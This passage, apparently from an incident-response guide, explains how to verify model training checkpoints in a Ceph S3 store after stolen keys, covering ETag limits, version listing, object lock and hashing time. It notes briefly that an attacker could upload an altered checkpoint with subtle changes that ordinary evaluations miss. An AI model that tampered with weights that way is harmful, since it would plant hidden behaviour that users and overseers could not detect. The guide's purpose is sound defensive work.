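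In both cases the store calculates the ETag from whatever it receives. If an attacker uploads an altered checkpoint with a stolen key, the store gives it a matching ETag. A SHA-256 checksum stored with the object has the same weakness, because the attacker supplies a new one with the upload. These values are good at detecting accidental damage, and an old ETag saved elsewhere can reveal a change. But a match between an object and its current ETag doesn't show who uploaded it or whether they should have.

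### Finding the earlier version

On a bucket with versioning, this command lists every version of each checkpoint with its time and size:

```
aws s3api list-object-versions --bucket checkpoints \
  --endpoint-url https://store.example:9000 --output text \
  --query 'Versions[].[Key,VersionId,LastModified,Size]'
```

A checkpoint with two versions is a good place to start an investigation. The older version still needs a hash check because it could also be forged. Ordinary downloads return the newest version, so a recovery job must request the correct version by its ID.

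Object lock helps protect the older version from deletion through S3. It doesn't stop someone from adding a bad newer version, or protect against an attacker who forged a CephX ticket and changed the data beneath the gateway. Organisations that rely on a copy at a second Ceph site should check the lock settings there too, because Ceph 20.2.5 fixed a problem with synchronising them between sites.

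If no trusted hashes exist, operators may be able to compare the stored checkpoints with old backups or copies on training nodes. Without those, resuming from the last checkpoint whose history is known is safer, even if that means repeating some training. Testing the model's behaviour provides much weaker evidence, because an attacker can make a small change that ordinary evaluations don't reveal.

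### How long the check takes

At 2 GB per second, reading and hashing a 980 GB checkpoint takes about eight minutes. A store with 500 of them holds 490 TB, and one reader needs nearly three days to check everything. Over a 10 Gbit/s network connection, this takes at least four and a half days.

One SHA-256 calculation can't be split across machines, but different machines can check different checkpoints. Four machines reading at full speed would finish in about 17 hours if the store could deliver 8 GB per second.

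Training can resume before all 500 checkpoints have been checked. The first to check are the one the job will resume from and any that are serving users. Once the resume checkpoint passes, the administrator can reopen the store to that job alone, with its new key, while the readers work through the rest. Other users can return once the checkpoints they need have passed and a test from their network has confirmed that the old keys no longer work.
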